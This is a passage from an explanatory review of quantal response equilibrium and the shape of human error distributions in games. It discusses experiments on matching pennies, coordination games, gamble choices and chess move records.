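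S equilibrium predicts sets whose size can be adjusted with ε, a number between 0 and 1. The best action must be the most common, and every other action must be less than ε times as common. Beliefs only have to identify the correct best action. Goeree and García-Pola tested the model on 13 games with 141 subjects. With ε at about one sixth, the predicted sets covered 5% of the possible outcomes and captured 58% of the data. Regular QRE captured 59% of the data, but its sets covered 21% of the possible outcomes.

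They also rejected logit equilibrium in nine of the 13 games, even though they fitted a separate λ to each. Tails can't explain some of these failures. In one game, two actions had identical payoffs, but subjects chose one 65% of the time and the other 29%. In another, subjects chose one action 88% of the time and another 6%, although at those frequencies the two had the same payoff to within rounding. Subjects lost nothing by choosing one of these actions over the other, so no theory of large mistakes can account for the uneven choices.

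The drawback of this approach is that ε limits a mistake that loses 1 and a mistake that loses 100 in the same way. In Ann's gamble on Bob, an ε of one sixth means only that he errs less than 14% of the time. The gamble could then be worth anything from 2 to about −12.6, so she can't tell whether to take it.

### Many types in one game

An analyst can learn more of the choice curve from a single game if the players' payoffs differ. Suppose any one of several people can provide something worth 10 to everyone by paying a private cost. If someone else volunteers half the time, volunteering adds 5 minus the cost to a person's expected payoff. A person with a cost of 0 loses 5 by not volunteering, a person with a cost of 10 loses 5 by volunteering, and people with costs in between lose less by making the wrong choice. An analyst who knows the costs can therefore observe mistakes at every loss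 from 0 to 5 while the opponents' behaviour stays the same.

*Quantal response equilibrium with a continuum of types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2025) works out all the QRE outcomes for a class of such games with two actions, including this volunteer's dilemma. It uses the result to build tests that don't assume a shape for the error distribution, and applies them to an earlier experiment by Carrillo and Palfrey. The curve still stops at the largest loss that any type faces, and the choices of different types lie on one curve only if those types have the same error distribution.

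### Why the tail is hardest to learn

Experimenters can put any numbers in a payoff table, but expected payoffs also depend on how the opponents play. Haile and colleagues note that this can make it difficult to vary the losses enough to trace out the error distribution. In the card games above, the payoffs ranged from 10 to 55 points, but at the frequencies with which the students played, no action lost more than 5.4 points on average, or about five US cents.

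Telling even very different tails apart takes a lot of data when losses are small. Statisticians have long known this about logit and probit, and Chambers and Cox studied how to distinguish such curves in 1967. Suppose people follow the logit rule with λ = 1, and an experimenter divides their choices equally among losses of 1, 2 and 3. The experimenter needs roughly 17,000 choices for logit to fit better than the best probit curve 95% of the time. With losses of 1, 3 and 5, about 5,500 are enough, but the extra information comes from very few mistakes. At a loss of 5, logit predicts about 12 mistakes in that sample and the best probit curve predicts about six.

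Heavy tails can be even harder to detect at small losses. If people follow logit with λ = 1 and a 5% lapse rate, the experimenter needs roughly 26,000 choices at losses of 1, 2 and 3 to distinguish their behavior from the best plain logit curve with the same reliability. But 100 choices at a loss of 10 are usually enough. The chance of at least one mistake in those 100 choices is 92% with lapses and less than half a percent under plain logit with λ = 1. Even with λ = 0.8, plain logit would produce a mistake in only about 3% of such samples.

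Confirming that a tail is thin takes far more data than showing that it is heavy. If nobody makes a mistake in 1,000 choices at a loss of 10, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but 0.3% is still 66 times the logit rate. Experiments with large losses can therefore reject logit quickly if large mistakes are common, but they can hardly ever establish that large mistakes are as rare as logit implies.

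Even a clear excess of large mistakes wouldn't show whether Bob had a large error or misjudged what Ann would do. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) therefore also ask players what they expect their opponents to do. Because they vary the payoffs systematically, they can estimate how actions respond to beliefs separately from how beliefs vary around the opponents' actual behaviour.

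### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed in 2021 that decision times can therefore reveal which option a person prefers, even if the analyst knows nothing about the shape of the errors. Suppose that larger perceived gaps between the options lead to faster decisions. The choices made before any given deadline are then those with a perceived gap above some cutoff. If Bob has chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline, then above every cutoff, gaps in A's favour are at least as common as gaps in B's favour. The average gap therefore can't favour B, and since the errors average zero, B can't be the better option.

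Response times can rule out the rigged errors from the start of the section. Nine times out of ten, the worse action seems to be worth 3 and the better one 2, so Bob should choose the worse action slowly. In the remaining cases, the worse action seems to be worth −17, so he should choose the better one very quickly. If he is actually faster when he makes his more common choice, those errors can't explain his behavior.

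Response times could in principle also extend what an experiment reveals about the tail. Write F for the distribution of the error difference, as before, and c for the cutoff that matches a deadline. Bob makes a mistake that loses Δ before the deadline only if the error difference exceeds Δ by at least c, so

P(mistake at loss Δ before the deadline) = 1 − F(Δ + c)

This equals the overall frequency of mistakes at a loss of Δ + c. When c is 5, the frequency of quick mistakes at a loss of 5 could therefore be used in place of the overall frequency of mistakes at a loss of 10. To find the deadline at which c is 5, the experimenter can offer Bob two actions with equal payoffs and adjust the deadline until he quickly chooses a given one of them as often as he makes a mistake that loses 5.

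The method assumes that response times relate to the perceived gap in the same way in every decision. It also handles lapses badly. If Bob clicks the wrong button without thinking, the calculation treats his choice as an enormous error in judging the payoffs, because it was both fast and wrong.

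## An experiment that estimated the error distribution in matching pennies

Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated the error distribution from people's choices instead of assuming its shape. One game isn't enough to estimate it, so they used 400 versions of matching pennies that differ only in two prizes, and assumed that each player's errors have the same distribution in all of them. *Games and Economic Behavior* published the study in 2026, according to the Bank of Canada's *Erhao Xie* page, but the results below come from the 2024 working paper.

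### The game

Ann wins if the two choices match and Bob wins if they differ. The table gives their payoffs in euros, with Ann's first.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: heads | m₁, 8 | 8, 16 |
| Ann: tails | 8, m₂ | 16, 8 |

Each of the prizes m₁ and m₂ took one of 20 values from €10 to €48, and the other payoffs never changed. If Bob chooses heads with probability q, then heads pays Ann more than tails by

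m₁q − 8

euros on average. In the same way, if Ann chooses heads with probability p, heads pays Bob m₂(1 − p) − 8 more than tails.

The participants were 100 students in Vienna, half in Ann's role and half in Bob's. They kept their roles for 200 rounds, but their opponents and the prizes changed. Each student received the earnings from one randomly chosen round plus €5 for showing up, which came to €19.18 on average. Paying for a single round discourages people from hedging across rounds, but it also lowers the expected cost of each mistake. An action that lost €15 on average lowered a student's expected earnings by only 7.5 cents, because each round had a 1 in 200 chance of counting.

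### Separating errors from utility

Suppose first that Ann's prize is €16, so heads pays her 16q − 8 more than tails. When Bob's prize rises, he chooses heads more often, and heads becomes better for Ann even though her own payoffs haven't changed. Plotting how often she chooses heads at each value of q gives her choice curve, and therefore her error distribution. At q = 1/2 both actions are equally good, so if she still favours one, she has a bias towards it.

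The same data reveal how much Ann values larger prizes. Write u(m) for the utility of a payoff of m minus the utility of €8. If she chooses heads equally often in two games, heads must have the same expected advantage in both, whatever the shape of her errors. Suppose this happens when her prize is €16 and Bob chooses heads with probability q, and again when her prize is m and he chooses heads with probability q′. Then

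[u(m) + u(16)]q′ − u(16) = 2u(16)q − u(16)

and therefore

u(m)/u(16) = 2q/q′ − 1

For example, suppose Ann chooses heads 60% of the time both when her prize is €16 and q is 0.55 and when her prize is €40 and q′ is 0.22. The ratio is then 4. The €40 prize is €32 above the losing payoff and the €16 prize is €8 above it, also a ratio of 4, so she values money in proportion to its amount. If q′ had to be 0.275 instead for her to choose heads 60% of the time, the ratio would be 3, and her utility would be curved.

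A few values of Ann's prize are enough to work out both her utility and her errors. The other values provide a test, because the choice curve has to be the same for all of them. Hoelzemann and colleagues fitted all the games together, approximating utility with a polynomial and the error distribution with a mixture of two normal curves. They added six terms that let players depart from quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in the half of the games where both prizes were between €16 and €42. If QRE is correct, these terms should be zero. With six terms, a test statistic above 12.6 rejects QRE at the 5% level.

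Hoelzemann and colleagues first tried the method on simulated players. When ten players in each role all followed QRE, the test wrongly rejected QRE 7 to 8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the players instead reasoned only a limited number of steps about each other, the test rejected QRE at least 94% of the time, even at the stricter 1% level.

The simulations also show that wrongly assuming logit errors can lead an analyst to reject QRE when it holds. When half the simulated choices had high precision and half had low precision, the test wrongly rejected QRE 33% of the time. When the errors were also biased towards one action, it did so every time. A rejection of QRE with logit errors may therefore not be evidence against QRE itself.

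### What the estimates show

The table gives the test statistics for the real participants, with all the people in a role treated as one player.

| | Logit errors | Error distribution estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Utility equal to money | 245.68 | 94.74 |
| Utility estimated | 181.53 | 93.81 |

All four versions fail the test, including the one that estimates both utility and errors. But with 20,000 choices, the test can detect small departures from QRE. The test also treats the choices as independent, although each person made 200 of them. Lasting differences between people may therefore have inflated the statistics.

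Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore also measured how close each model came to the best possible fit. On their scale, 0% is the fit of a model that treats every choice as a coin toss, and 100% is the fit of a flexible curve that uses the two prizes to predict how often people choose heads. Both versions with an estimated error distribution scored above 90%. They also did best when the researchers fitted the models to half the participants and predicted the choices of the other half. Even the version with logit errors and money payoffs fitted far better than Nash equilibrium with an estimated utility function.

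Compared with a logistic distribution of the same variance, the estimated distribution had more small errors, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones. Its mean was not zero, as people chose as if the action at the top of the screen were worth about €3 more than it was. In a logit model with the precision estimated in this experiment, a €3 bias would shift the choice probabilities from 50% each to about 64% and 36%.

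The sign of the published estimate implies that the favoured action was tails, whose prize was always €16. Participants may therefore have liked tails because its prize was familiar rather than because of its position. If tails was always at the top, the data can't separate the two explanations.

### Is the improvement due to a heavy tail?

The drop from 245.68 to 94.74 doesn't measure the effect of the tail alone. The logit versions assume that players have no bias towards either action, while the versions with an estimated error distribution allow one. None of the four versions combines logit errors with a bias, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the €3 bias and how much from the shape of the errors. The simulations give some reason to suspect the bias, since logit failed far more often when the errors were biased as well as mixed. A version with logit errors and one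 extra number for the bias would help settle the question.

Differences between people are another possible explanation. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer studied equilibria among logit players who differ in precision, and Hoelzemann and colleagues point out that their own pooled estimate allows for such a population. Their estimate of λ for logit players is about 0.19 per euro. If half the players instead had a λ of 0.56 and the other half a λ of 0.14, the pooled errors would have the same variance, but the share of errors smaller than €5 would rise from 44% to 61%, the share between €5 and €25 would fall from 54% to 36%, and the share above €25 would rise from 1.8% to 3.2%. This is the pattern the experiment found, even though every player in the example follows the logit rule.

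The next table shows how often these two populations would choose the worse action.

| Average loss | Everyone at 0.19 | Half at 0.56, half at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | 28% | 20% |
| €10 | 13% | 10% |
| €15 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| €20 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| €30 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The mixed population makes more mistakes only when a mistake costs more than about €15. But the published regression of choices on prizes implies that the largest average loss anyone faced was also around €15. The choice curve depends on the average loss, although Ann could lose up to €40 in a single round if she guessed wrong. In units of 1/λ, €15 is only 2.8, and many of the choice rules compared earlier don't differ clearly until losses reach 5 or 10.

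The experiment can still detect a tail heavier than logit's over the range it covers, because the mixed population's curve flattens within that range. Raising the loss from €0 to €5 divides the odds of a mistake by about 4, while raising it from €10 to €15 divides them by only 1.9. Under logit, every extra €5 divides the odds by 2.6. The experiment can't directly show how common errors much larger than €15 are. The estimate for those errors depends on the assumption that errors follow a mixture of two normal curves.

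That assumption also limits the kinds of tail the method can find. Far enough out, a mixture of two normal curves, like a single one, has a thinner tail than logit. If we replace the two logit groups in the example with normal curves of the same widths, the mixture predicts only an eighth as many mistakes as ordinary logit at a loss of €60. The method could therefore never find a power law or a constant lapse rate, even if people behaved that way. Within the observed range, a wide normal curve could easily approximate either.

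Mistaken beliefs could produce the same pattern. If Ann overestimates Bob's probability of choosing heads by 0.1, she overestimates the advantage of heads by 0.1 × m₁, which is €1 when her prize is €10 and €4.80 when it is €48. So even if her beliefs are equally noisy in every game, her errors in judging payoffs are larger when the prize is larger. Pooling those games mixes narrow and wide error distributions, just as pooling careful and careless people does. Friedman and Ward asked players for their beliefs, which makes it possible to detect this noise.

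It would also break the assumption that errors have the same distribution in every game, and may partly explain why even the most flexible model fails the test. Hoelzemann and colleagues describe a version of their method that lets a player's errors depend on that player's own prizes. But that version requires at least two of each player's payoffs to vary, and the experiment varied only one.

### Own-payoff effects and risk aversion

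In the Nash equilibrium of this game, Ann's prize doesn't affect how often she chooses heads. Her probability of choosing heads has to keep Bob indifferent between his actions, so it depends only on his payoffs. In practice, people choose an action more often when its prize rises, which economists call an own-payoff effect. With Bob's prize at €16, the published regression implies that raising Ann's prize from €16 to €48 increases her frequency of heads from 47% to 67%. The Nash equilibrium prediction is 50% in both cases.

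Logit QRE predicts an own-payoff effect, but the predicted effect is often too large. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found this in an experiment by Jack Ochs, who gave one player a prize of 1, 4 or 9 for winning with a particular action. They suggested that people are risk averse, so each extra euro is worth less to them than the one before. If so, a prize of 9 is worth less than nine times as much as a prize of 1, and raising the prize has a smaller effect on choice.

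Goeree and colleagues kept logit errors but assumed that a payoff of x has a utility of x^(1−r), where r measures risk aversion. They estimated r at 0.42 for Ochs's games, 0.43 for four games run by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, and 0.44 for a new game. With an r of 0.43, a prize nine times as large has only about 3.5 times the utility. Risk aversion could also explain why multiplying one player's payoffs by four barely changed behaviour in the McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber experiment. That player chose the action with the larger prize 63% of the time before the change and 59% after. If utility were equal to money, logit would predict more precise choices at the larger stakes. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had instead tried to attribute the result to differences between people.

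The estimate of r for Ochs's games is puzzling, so the similarity of the estimates is weaker evidence for risk aversion than it may seem. Ochs paid people in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. In theory, someone who maximises expected utility should value each extra ticket equally, however risk averse they are. Goeree and colleagues concluded that the procedure hadn't removed risk aversion, but r may instead have compensated for errors that don't follow the logit rule. Goeree and colleagues also tried a model in which people misjudge probabilities, and it fitted Ochs's data almost as well. But in the fitted model people gave small probabilities too little weight, whereas earlier research had found that they give them too much.

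The new game provides better evidence for risk aversion. Each player chose between a safe action, which paid 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, which paid 10 or 370. If players care only about their average earnings and their errors aren't biased towards either action, the column player must take the risky action at least half the time in any QRE, whatever the tail of the error distribution. In the experiment, column players took it only 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions.

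A bias like the one in Vienna could also produce this result, because the payoff table listed the safe action first for both players. But the participants also chose between safe and risky lotteries with no opponent, and those choices gave an r of 0.31. Using that value in the game brings the logit prediction close to the observed choices. Risk aversion therefore seems to affect choices in this game, and no change to the tail of the error distribution could account for its effect.

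### Why estimating utility helped less in Vienna

In the Vienna data, estimating utility lowers the test statistic by 64 if the errors must follow the logit rule, but by less than 1 if the error distribution is also estimated. The estimated utility function is close to a straight line for payoffs up to about €40. So most of the curvature that seems to improve the logit model is unnecessary once the errors can have a different distribution.

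The two explanations are easy to confuse because the largest losses occur when prizes are large. If Ann often chooses tails when heads has a large prize, she may make more large mistakes than logit predicts, or she may not value the large prize that much. An analyst who assumes logit errors can fit her choices only with the second explanation.

To separate them, the analyst can compare games in which the average loss is the same but the prizes differ. Suppose Ann's prize is €24 and Bob chooses heads half the time, so choosing tails loses her €4 on average. She also loses €4 on average by choosing tails if her prize is €40 and Bob chooses heads 30% of the time. If only money matters, she should choose heads equally often in both games, whatever the shape of her errors. For their simulations, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a curved utility function based on earlier estimates by Goeree, Holt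 and Palfrey. With that function, heads would be clearly better for her at €24 but slightly worse than tails at €40. Across 400 pairs of prizes, the Vienna participants' choices were closer to the pattern expected if only money matters.

This is compatible with the evidence from the game with safe actions. In Vienna neither action was safe, because both paid only €8 when a player lost. The pooled estimate also assumes that everyone has the same utility function. If some participants disliked risk and others enjoyed it, their combined choices could look as if everyone cared only about the average payoff.

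### Testing one person at a time

Hoelzemann and colleagues also tested whether each participant followed some noisy choice rule, given how often the other side actually chose each action. When they assumed logit errors and treated money payoffs as utility, they rejected that hypothesis for 70% of participants. Estimating either utility or the error distribution instead lowered the share to about 50%, and estimating both lowered it to 30%.

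Some of those rejections are probably false alarms. In simulations with 200 rounds per person, the test wrongly rejected 8 to 13% of players who followed such a rule. It also rejected at least 94% of simulated players who instead reasoned one fewer step than their opponents, but other departures from the rule may be harder to detect. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, which assumed money payoffs and did not specify the error distribution, rejected noisy best response for fewer than half of its subjects, compared with about half in the closest version of the Vienna test.

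In the pooled data, estimating the error distribution helped far more than estimating utility, but for individuals the two helped about equally. We would expect this if people differ in precision, because pooling their data distorts the shape of the error distribution. It could also happen if people differ in their attitudes to risk, since those differences may cancel out in the pooled data. But differences in precision can't be the whole explanation, because logit errors with an estimated utility function still failed for about half the participants when each person had their own precision. Some of these people may have had heavy-tailed errors, but others may have preferred the action at the top of the screen.

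## Experiments on how errors respond to payoffs

The analysis of the Vienna experiment allowed almost any shape of error distribution but still assumed, as logit does, that an average loss of €5 produces the same error rate in every game. Other experiments have tested this assumption by changing how much players lose by making a mistake, counting deviations in repeated play, or asking people what they believe.

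### Multiplying the payoffs

Two of the matching pennies games in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) differ only in the scale of their payoffs. In the first, Ann gets 9 if both players choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, while Bob gets 1 if their choices differ. In the second, every payoff is four times as large. In the Nash equilibrium of both games, Ann chooses heads half the time and Bob chooses heads a tenth of the time.

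Under logit, quadrupling the payoffs has the same effect as quadrupling λ, so play should move closer to the Nash equilibrium. The table compares the players' choices with the logit equilibrium at λ = 1.5, which matches Bob's choices in the original game.

| Frequency of heads | Original payoffs | Payoffs × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, observed | 64% | 59% |
| Ann, logit | 89% | 68% |
| Bob, observed | 24% | 26% |
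| Bob, logit | 24% | 11% |

Bob should have chosen heads less than half as often in the larger game, but he chose it slightly more often. The λ implied by each player's choices, given how often the other chose heads, falls when the payoffs rise, from 4.0 to 1.4 for Bob and from 0.42 to 0.06 for Ann.

Ann and Bob also differ in precision by a factor of about ten within the same game. The model fitted significantly better when McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber let players differ. But a player with a fixed λ should still make fewer mistakes at a given belief when the stakes rise, so differences between players can weaken the predicted effect of larger payoffs but can't remove it. Risk aversion can also weaken the effect but not remove it. With the utility function that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey fitted to these games, quadrupling a payoff multiplies its utility by only 2.2, but Bob's λ would still have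 to fall from 4.0 to 2.6.

A heavier tail doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that the frequency of a mistake depends only on the payoff loss, and that quadrupling the loss never changes it. Mistakes are then as common at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 1, or 1/4, and so on down towards zero. People choose about evenly between actions that are almost equally good, so the mistake rate must be about half at every loss. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, proves a general version of this for regular QRE. If a model's predictions don't change when a constant is added to every payoff, and hardly change when the payoffs are multiplied, it must predict nearly random play. A choice curve can therefore be almost flat, as heavy-tailed curves are, over only part of the range of losses.

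Other experiments give mixed results. Friedman lists studies of betting games, public goods games and larger games without dominant actions in which the scale of the payoffs also had no effect. Larger stakes did change behaviour in centipede games (where two players take turns deciding whether to stop), in ultimatum games and in games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out bad actions. Friedman's impression is that the effects are usually small unless the stakes rise a lot and the game requires several steps of reasoning.

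### Putting the noise in beliefs

Friedman's alternative is noisy belief equilibrium, in which players always best respond, but to beliefs that vary at random. The median belief about how often an opponent chooses an action must be correct, and these beliefs must shift upwards when the opponent chooses that action more often.

In the original game, heads is Ann's best response whenever she believes that Bob chooses heads more than 10% of the time. In the model, she chooses heads 64% of the time because 64% of her beliefs are above that cutoff. Multiplying all the payoffs by four doesn't move the cutoff, so the model predicts no change in her behaviour. If her prize for heads were 1 instead of 9, the cutoff would be 50% and fewer of her beliefs would exceed it. The model can therefore explain why people respond to their own prize without predicting that they respond to the scale of all payoffs.

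Friedman proves that, within any single game of this kind, noisy belief equilibrium allows the same outcomes as regular QRE, so researchers can only tell the models apart by comparing games. In data from several experiments, a one-parameter version of noisy belief equilibrium fitted about as well as logit QRE when the games had similar stakes. It did better when the stakes differed, including in predictions for games not used to fit it.

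Like rational inattention, the model can't explain why people who care only about money would choose an action that is bad whatever the opponent does, such as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Friedman adds lapses to handle such games, and with them the model can also explain behaviour in centipede games.

How often people make a large mistake therefore depends on the reason for the loss as well as its size. Bob's mistake in Ann's original gamble lost him 5 whatever she did, so he would never make it if noisy beliefs were his only source of error. But if his mistake depends on misjudging Ann, he makes it just as often when it loses him ten times as much. As with the power rule, pooling games with different stakes could then create a heavy tail, even though Bob always chooses the best action given his beliefs.

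Noise might also depend on the payoffs people are used to. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2021) reports experiments in which the frequency of coordination depended on both the game being played and the distribution it was drawn from. The paper's explanation is that people have limited attention, so they perceive each payoff less precisely when payoffs vary over a wider range. If so, someone who has seen only large payoffs may treat a difference of 4 much as someone used to small payoffs treats a difference of 1. The paper attributes about half of the noise in behaviour to this misperception.

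### Plotting choices against stated beliefs

Friedman and Ward also mainly used versions of matching pennies. Ann gets X if both players choose heads and 20 if both choose tails, and Bob gets 20 if they differ. Payoffs are measured in percentage points of the player's chance of winning a prize. Subjects played the game several times at each of six values of X, stated what they expected their opponent to do, and did not learn any results during the experiment.

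The researchers used subjects' stated beliefs to plot how often they chose an action against the payoff they expected from it. The curve rises over the whole range of expected payoffs, in both roles of every game. This is evidence against a player who best responds to the stated belief except for occasional lapses, because that player's curve would jump once, where the two actions are equally good, and be flat everywhere else. But logit, Cauchy errors and logit with lapses all produce rising curves.

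In Ann's role, there was also a range of beliefs in each game at which people chose the action with the higher average payoff less than half the time. This happened where that action was also more likely to pay zero. For example, suppose X is 80 and Ann thinks that Bob will choose heads with probability 0.25. Heads then pays 20 on average and tails pays 15, but heads pays nothing 75% of the time and tails only 25%.

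Friedman and Ward explain this with curved utility, for percentage points instead of money. With the curvature that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey estimated, Ann would prefer heads only if she thought Bob's probability of heads was above 31%, instead of 20%. The same curvature has no effect on Bob, who can only get 20 or nothing, and Friedman and Ward found no such violations in his role. If utility is linear in the payoffs, changing the tail of the error distribution can't explain Ann's choices, because any rule that has people choose the better action more often makes the wrong prediction at those beliefs.

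Players in Bob's role chose badly because their beliefs were wrong. When X was large, they expected Ann to choose heads almost always, although she chose fairly evenly. Players in Ann's role made much smaller errors, which leaned towards believing that Bob chose at random. Friedman and Ward think that having the unusual prize made players in Ann's role reason more carefully about their opponents. The same players also showed more sophisticated reasoning in separate games.

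These biases distort any estimate of precision that assumes correct beliefs. Suppose Ann chooses heads 55% of the time but Bob thinks she chooses it 80% of the time. His better action pays 2 points more on average, but he thinks it pays 12 more, so his choices will look about six times as precise as they are. A similar distortion may have contributed to the tenfold gap between Bob and Ann in the McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber data, since curved utility would also make Ann look less precise than she is.

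Friedman and Ward also calculated how people would have played with noise only in their choices or only in their beliefs. Neither version reproduced the data well. Noise in choices mattered more for players in Ann's role, while noise in beliefs mattered more for players in Bob's.

Stated beliefs may be noisy measures of the beliefs that people act on. Friedman and Ward show that, under mild assumptions, this noise can't explain the violations they found, but it does make the far end of the curve hard to interpret. If Ann accidentally reports 80% when she means 20%, a sensible choice looks like a large mistake, and a few such reports are enough to create a heavy tail.

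### Deviations in coordination games

In the two best-known experiments on noise in coordination games, people played many rounds and usually chose the best reply to what the others had just done, and the researchers studied the exceptions. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) found that 96% of choices were best replies when people played on a network. Deviations were rarer when they meant giving up more payoff, which is evidence against the lapse rule. Deviation rates also differed between people and varied with recent payoffs in a way that suggested trial and error.

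Lim and Neary (2016) came to a different conclusion in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. In each of their 12 sessions, 20 people chose between actions a and b for 200 rounds. Everyone wanted to match the others, but group A preferred to match on a and group B on b. In the first of three games, a member of group A who chose a earned 57 points times the share of other people choosing a, and one who chose b earned 43 points times the share choosing b. For group B, the numbers were 33 and 67. After each round, people saw how many had chosen each action.

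About 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. Lim and Neary ran a regression to see what predicted deviations from the best reply. Logit predicts fewer deviations when the best reply pays more, and more deviations when the deviation pays more. In the data from all three games, a higher payoff from the best reply reduced deviations, but the payoff from the deviation had no clear effect. No session clearly showed both effects.

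Taken at face value, this means that someone who could earn 50 is as likely to choose an option that pays 30 as one that pays nothing. The result contradicts logit and every other rule based only on payoff differences, however heavy its tail. But the result is uncertain, because the effect of the best reply's payoff was statistically significant in only four of the 12 sessions, three of them in the third game.

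This design also makes it almost impossible to separate the effects of the two payoffs. For a member of group A in the first game, each additional person who chooses a raises the payoff of a by 3 points and lowers that of b by about 2.3. As long as a remains the best reply, the payoff of the deviation is therefore an exact function of the payoff of the best reply. The regression can separate their effects only by comparing different groups, or situations in which different actions are best. But those groups and situations also differ in whether people like the current convention.

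A simpler comparison suggests that losses do matter. For each group, the table shows what a person would lose by deviating alone when everyone else has coordinated on an action, and how often people deviated when that action was the best reply.

| Best reply and group | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, group A | 57 points, 2.3% | 58 points, 1.4% | 58 points, 6.5% |
| a, group B | 33 points, 21% | 29 points, 18% | 20 points, 35% |
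| b, group A | 43 points, 16% | 42 points, 79% | 42 points, 13% |
| b, group B | 67 points, 9.4% | 71 points, 4.8% | 80 points, 1.5% |

The 79% probably comes from few choices, since play in that game settled on *a*. A logit rule with λ = 0.045 per point comes within six percentage points of the other 11 frequencies. It predicts that people deviate 29% of the time when doing so loses them 20 points, and 2.7% of the time when it loses them 80. This is only a rough check, because people weren't always fully coordinated and their actual losses were often smaller than those in the table. The rule also overstates how often group A deviated from *a* in the first two games, by a factor of three to five. Still, the check shows that logit can explain much of what Lim and Neary call directed deviations, where the group that dislikes a convention deviates from it more, because that group loses less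 by deviating.

Logit can't explain why the same people kept deviating. People who had deviated in the previous round did so again about half the time, while everyone else deviated 3 to 4% of the time. Lim and Neary suggest that people did this deliberately to change the convention, and some subjects said so in a survey afterwards. In the first game, a member of group B who holds out for b gives up as much as 33 points a round but gains 34 extra points in every later round if the whole population switches, in which case the loss in a single round overstates the total loss from deviating.

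Differences between people could produce the same persistence without any such plan. Suppose that 91% of people deviate 2% of the time and the other 9% deviate 65% of the time, independently in every round. The overall deviation rate is then 7.7%. The chance of a deviation is 50% after another deviation and 4.2% after a best reply. These figures are close to those in the experiment. The regression didn't account for lasting differences between individuals, so it can't distinguish a stubborn minority from people who are occasionally stubborn for a while.

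The two experiments are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Both found fewer deviations when following the convention was more rewarding. Mäs and Nax measured the loss from deviating, while Lim and Neary tried to separate its two components. The subjects also had different information. According to Lim and Neary, Mäs and Nax's subjects knew neither the structure of their network nor other people's payoffs, so they had less reason to hold out as a signal to others. This would fit Mäs and Nax's finding that deviations hardly clustered in time. But half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six possible payoff levels, compared with 80 in each of Lim and Neary's games, which makes it harder to trace how deviations respond to the payoff lost.

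Lim and Neary later described both experiments as evidence that deviations depend on payoffs, in a paper with Hwang and another colleague, *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (2018). The paper also reports a new experiment with more than two possible contracts, so that people could deviate by asking for either more or less than their best reply. Deviations again depended on payoffs, and 83% of them could be interpreted as attempts to get more. Subjects didn't know what their opponents could earn, so a concern for fairness can't explain this. A choice rule for such games may therefore need to account for what a deviation could achieve as well as what it loses now. That affects which convention the theory predicts will last.

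### Logit's best result

Logit has done better in choices between gambles, where people don't have to guess what an opponent will do. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory’s Functional Menagerie*, gave 96 people 90 choices between pairs of gambles, such as a 90% chance of £10,000 against a 60% chance of £20,000. In cumulative prospect theory, people transform both the amounts and the probabilities before they compare gambles. Stott combined eight ways of transforming amounts, eight ways of transforming probabilities and four choice rules into 256 models, fitted each model to each person separately, and ranked the models with a penalty for extra parameters.

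The model with the best average rank used logit. It averaged 48.9, compared with 54.0 for the same model with probit and 55.1 with the power rule. Of these two differences, only the one from probit was statistically significant. When ranks were averaged over all the ways of transforming amounts and probabilities, the power rule came first at 107, followed by logit at 117, probit at 120 and a constant error rate at 169.

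The constant error rate, which amounts to best responding with lapses, was the only one of these rivals with a heavier tail than logit. It performed poorly, which is good evidence that errors depend on the size of the loss. But Stott didn't test logit with lapses, and only suggested Cauchy errors for future research. Some evidence for a combined rule comes from a study Stott cites by Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, in which probit with added lapses did better than either probit or lapses alone. The estimated lapse rate fell from 11% at the start of their experiment to 1.4% at the end.

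Stott's questions were also a poor test of large mistakes. None included a gamble that was worse than the alternative in every respect, and Stott chose questions that would divide people, because questions that everyone answers the same way reveal little about preferences. In each of two fairly easy questions, only one person in 96 took a 10% chance of £40,000 over a gamble that guaranteed at least £10,000 and was worth far more on average. If everyone lapsed and chose at random 5% of the time, we would expect about five such choices across the two questions, but we would still see two or fewer about 14% of the time. The stakes were also much smaller than they appeared, since Stott scaled the amounts down so that nobody could win more than £5 from a gamble.

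## Chess records: which mistakes players make and how often

The laboratory experiments recorded few large mistakes, because the losses were small or the researchers chose questions on which people would disagree. But chess players regularly ruin a good position with a single move in tournaments that matter to them, and databases preserve the games. Regan's *Large data, regularities, and illusions* (2019) describes 10.6 million positions from 240,000 games by 58,000 players.

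The payoffs come from chess programs, known as engines. An engine searches possible continuations and gives each legal move a value in pawns. A value of −1 means the player is about as badly off as someone a pawn down. Payoff losses are therefore also measured in pawns. Engines now easily beat the world champion, so their values are more reliable than any human's.

Chess players also take turns and see the whole board, so an analyst can treat each move as a choice from the legal options without estimating what a player believes the opponent is choosing at the same time. Chess can therefore be used to test the choice rule but not quantal response equilibrium.

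### Logit at London 1883

In *London Calling*, Regan tested logit on 10,289 positions from 168 games at the London tournament of 1883, using values from the engine Stockfish 7. Regan set the precision so that logit predicted the right frequency of best moves, 47.34%, and used the other frequencies as checks. The table also includes the stretched exponential, which raises the loss to a power, and Regan's own double-logarithm rule. Asterisks mark the fitted quantities.

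| | Observed | Logit | Stretched exponential | Double logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 47.3% | 47.3%* | 47.3%* | 47.3%* |
| Second-best | 16.9% | 13.8% | 10.9% | 17.4% |
| Third-best | 9.3% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
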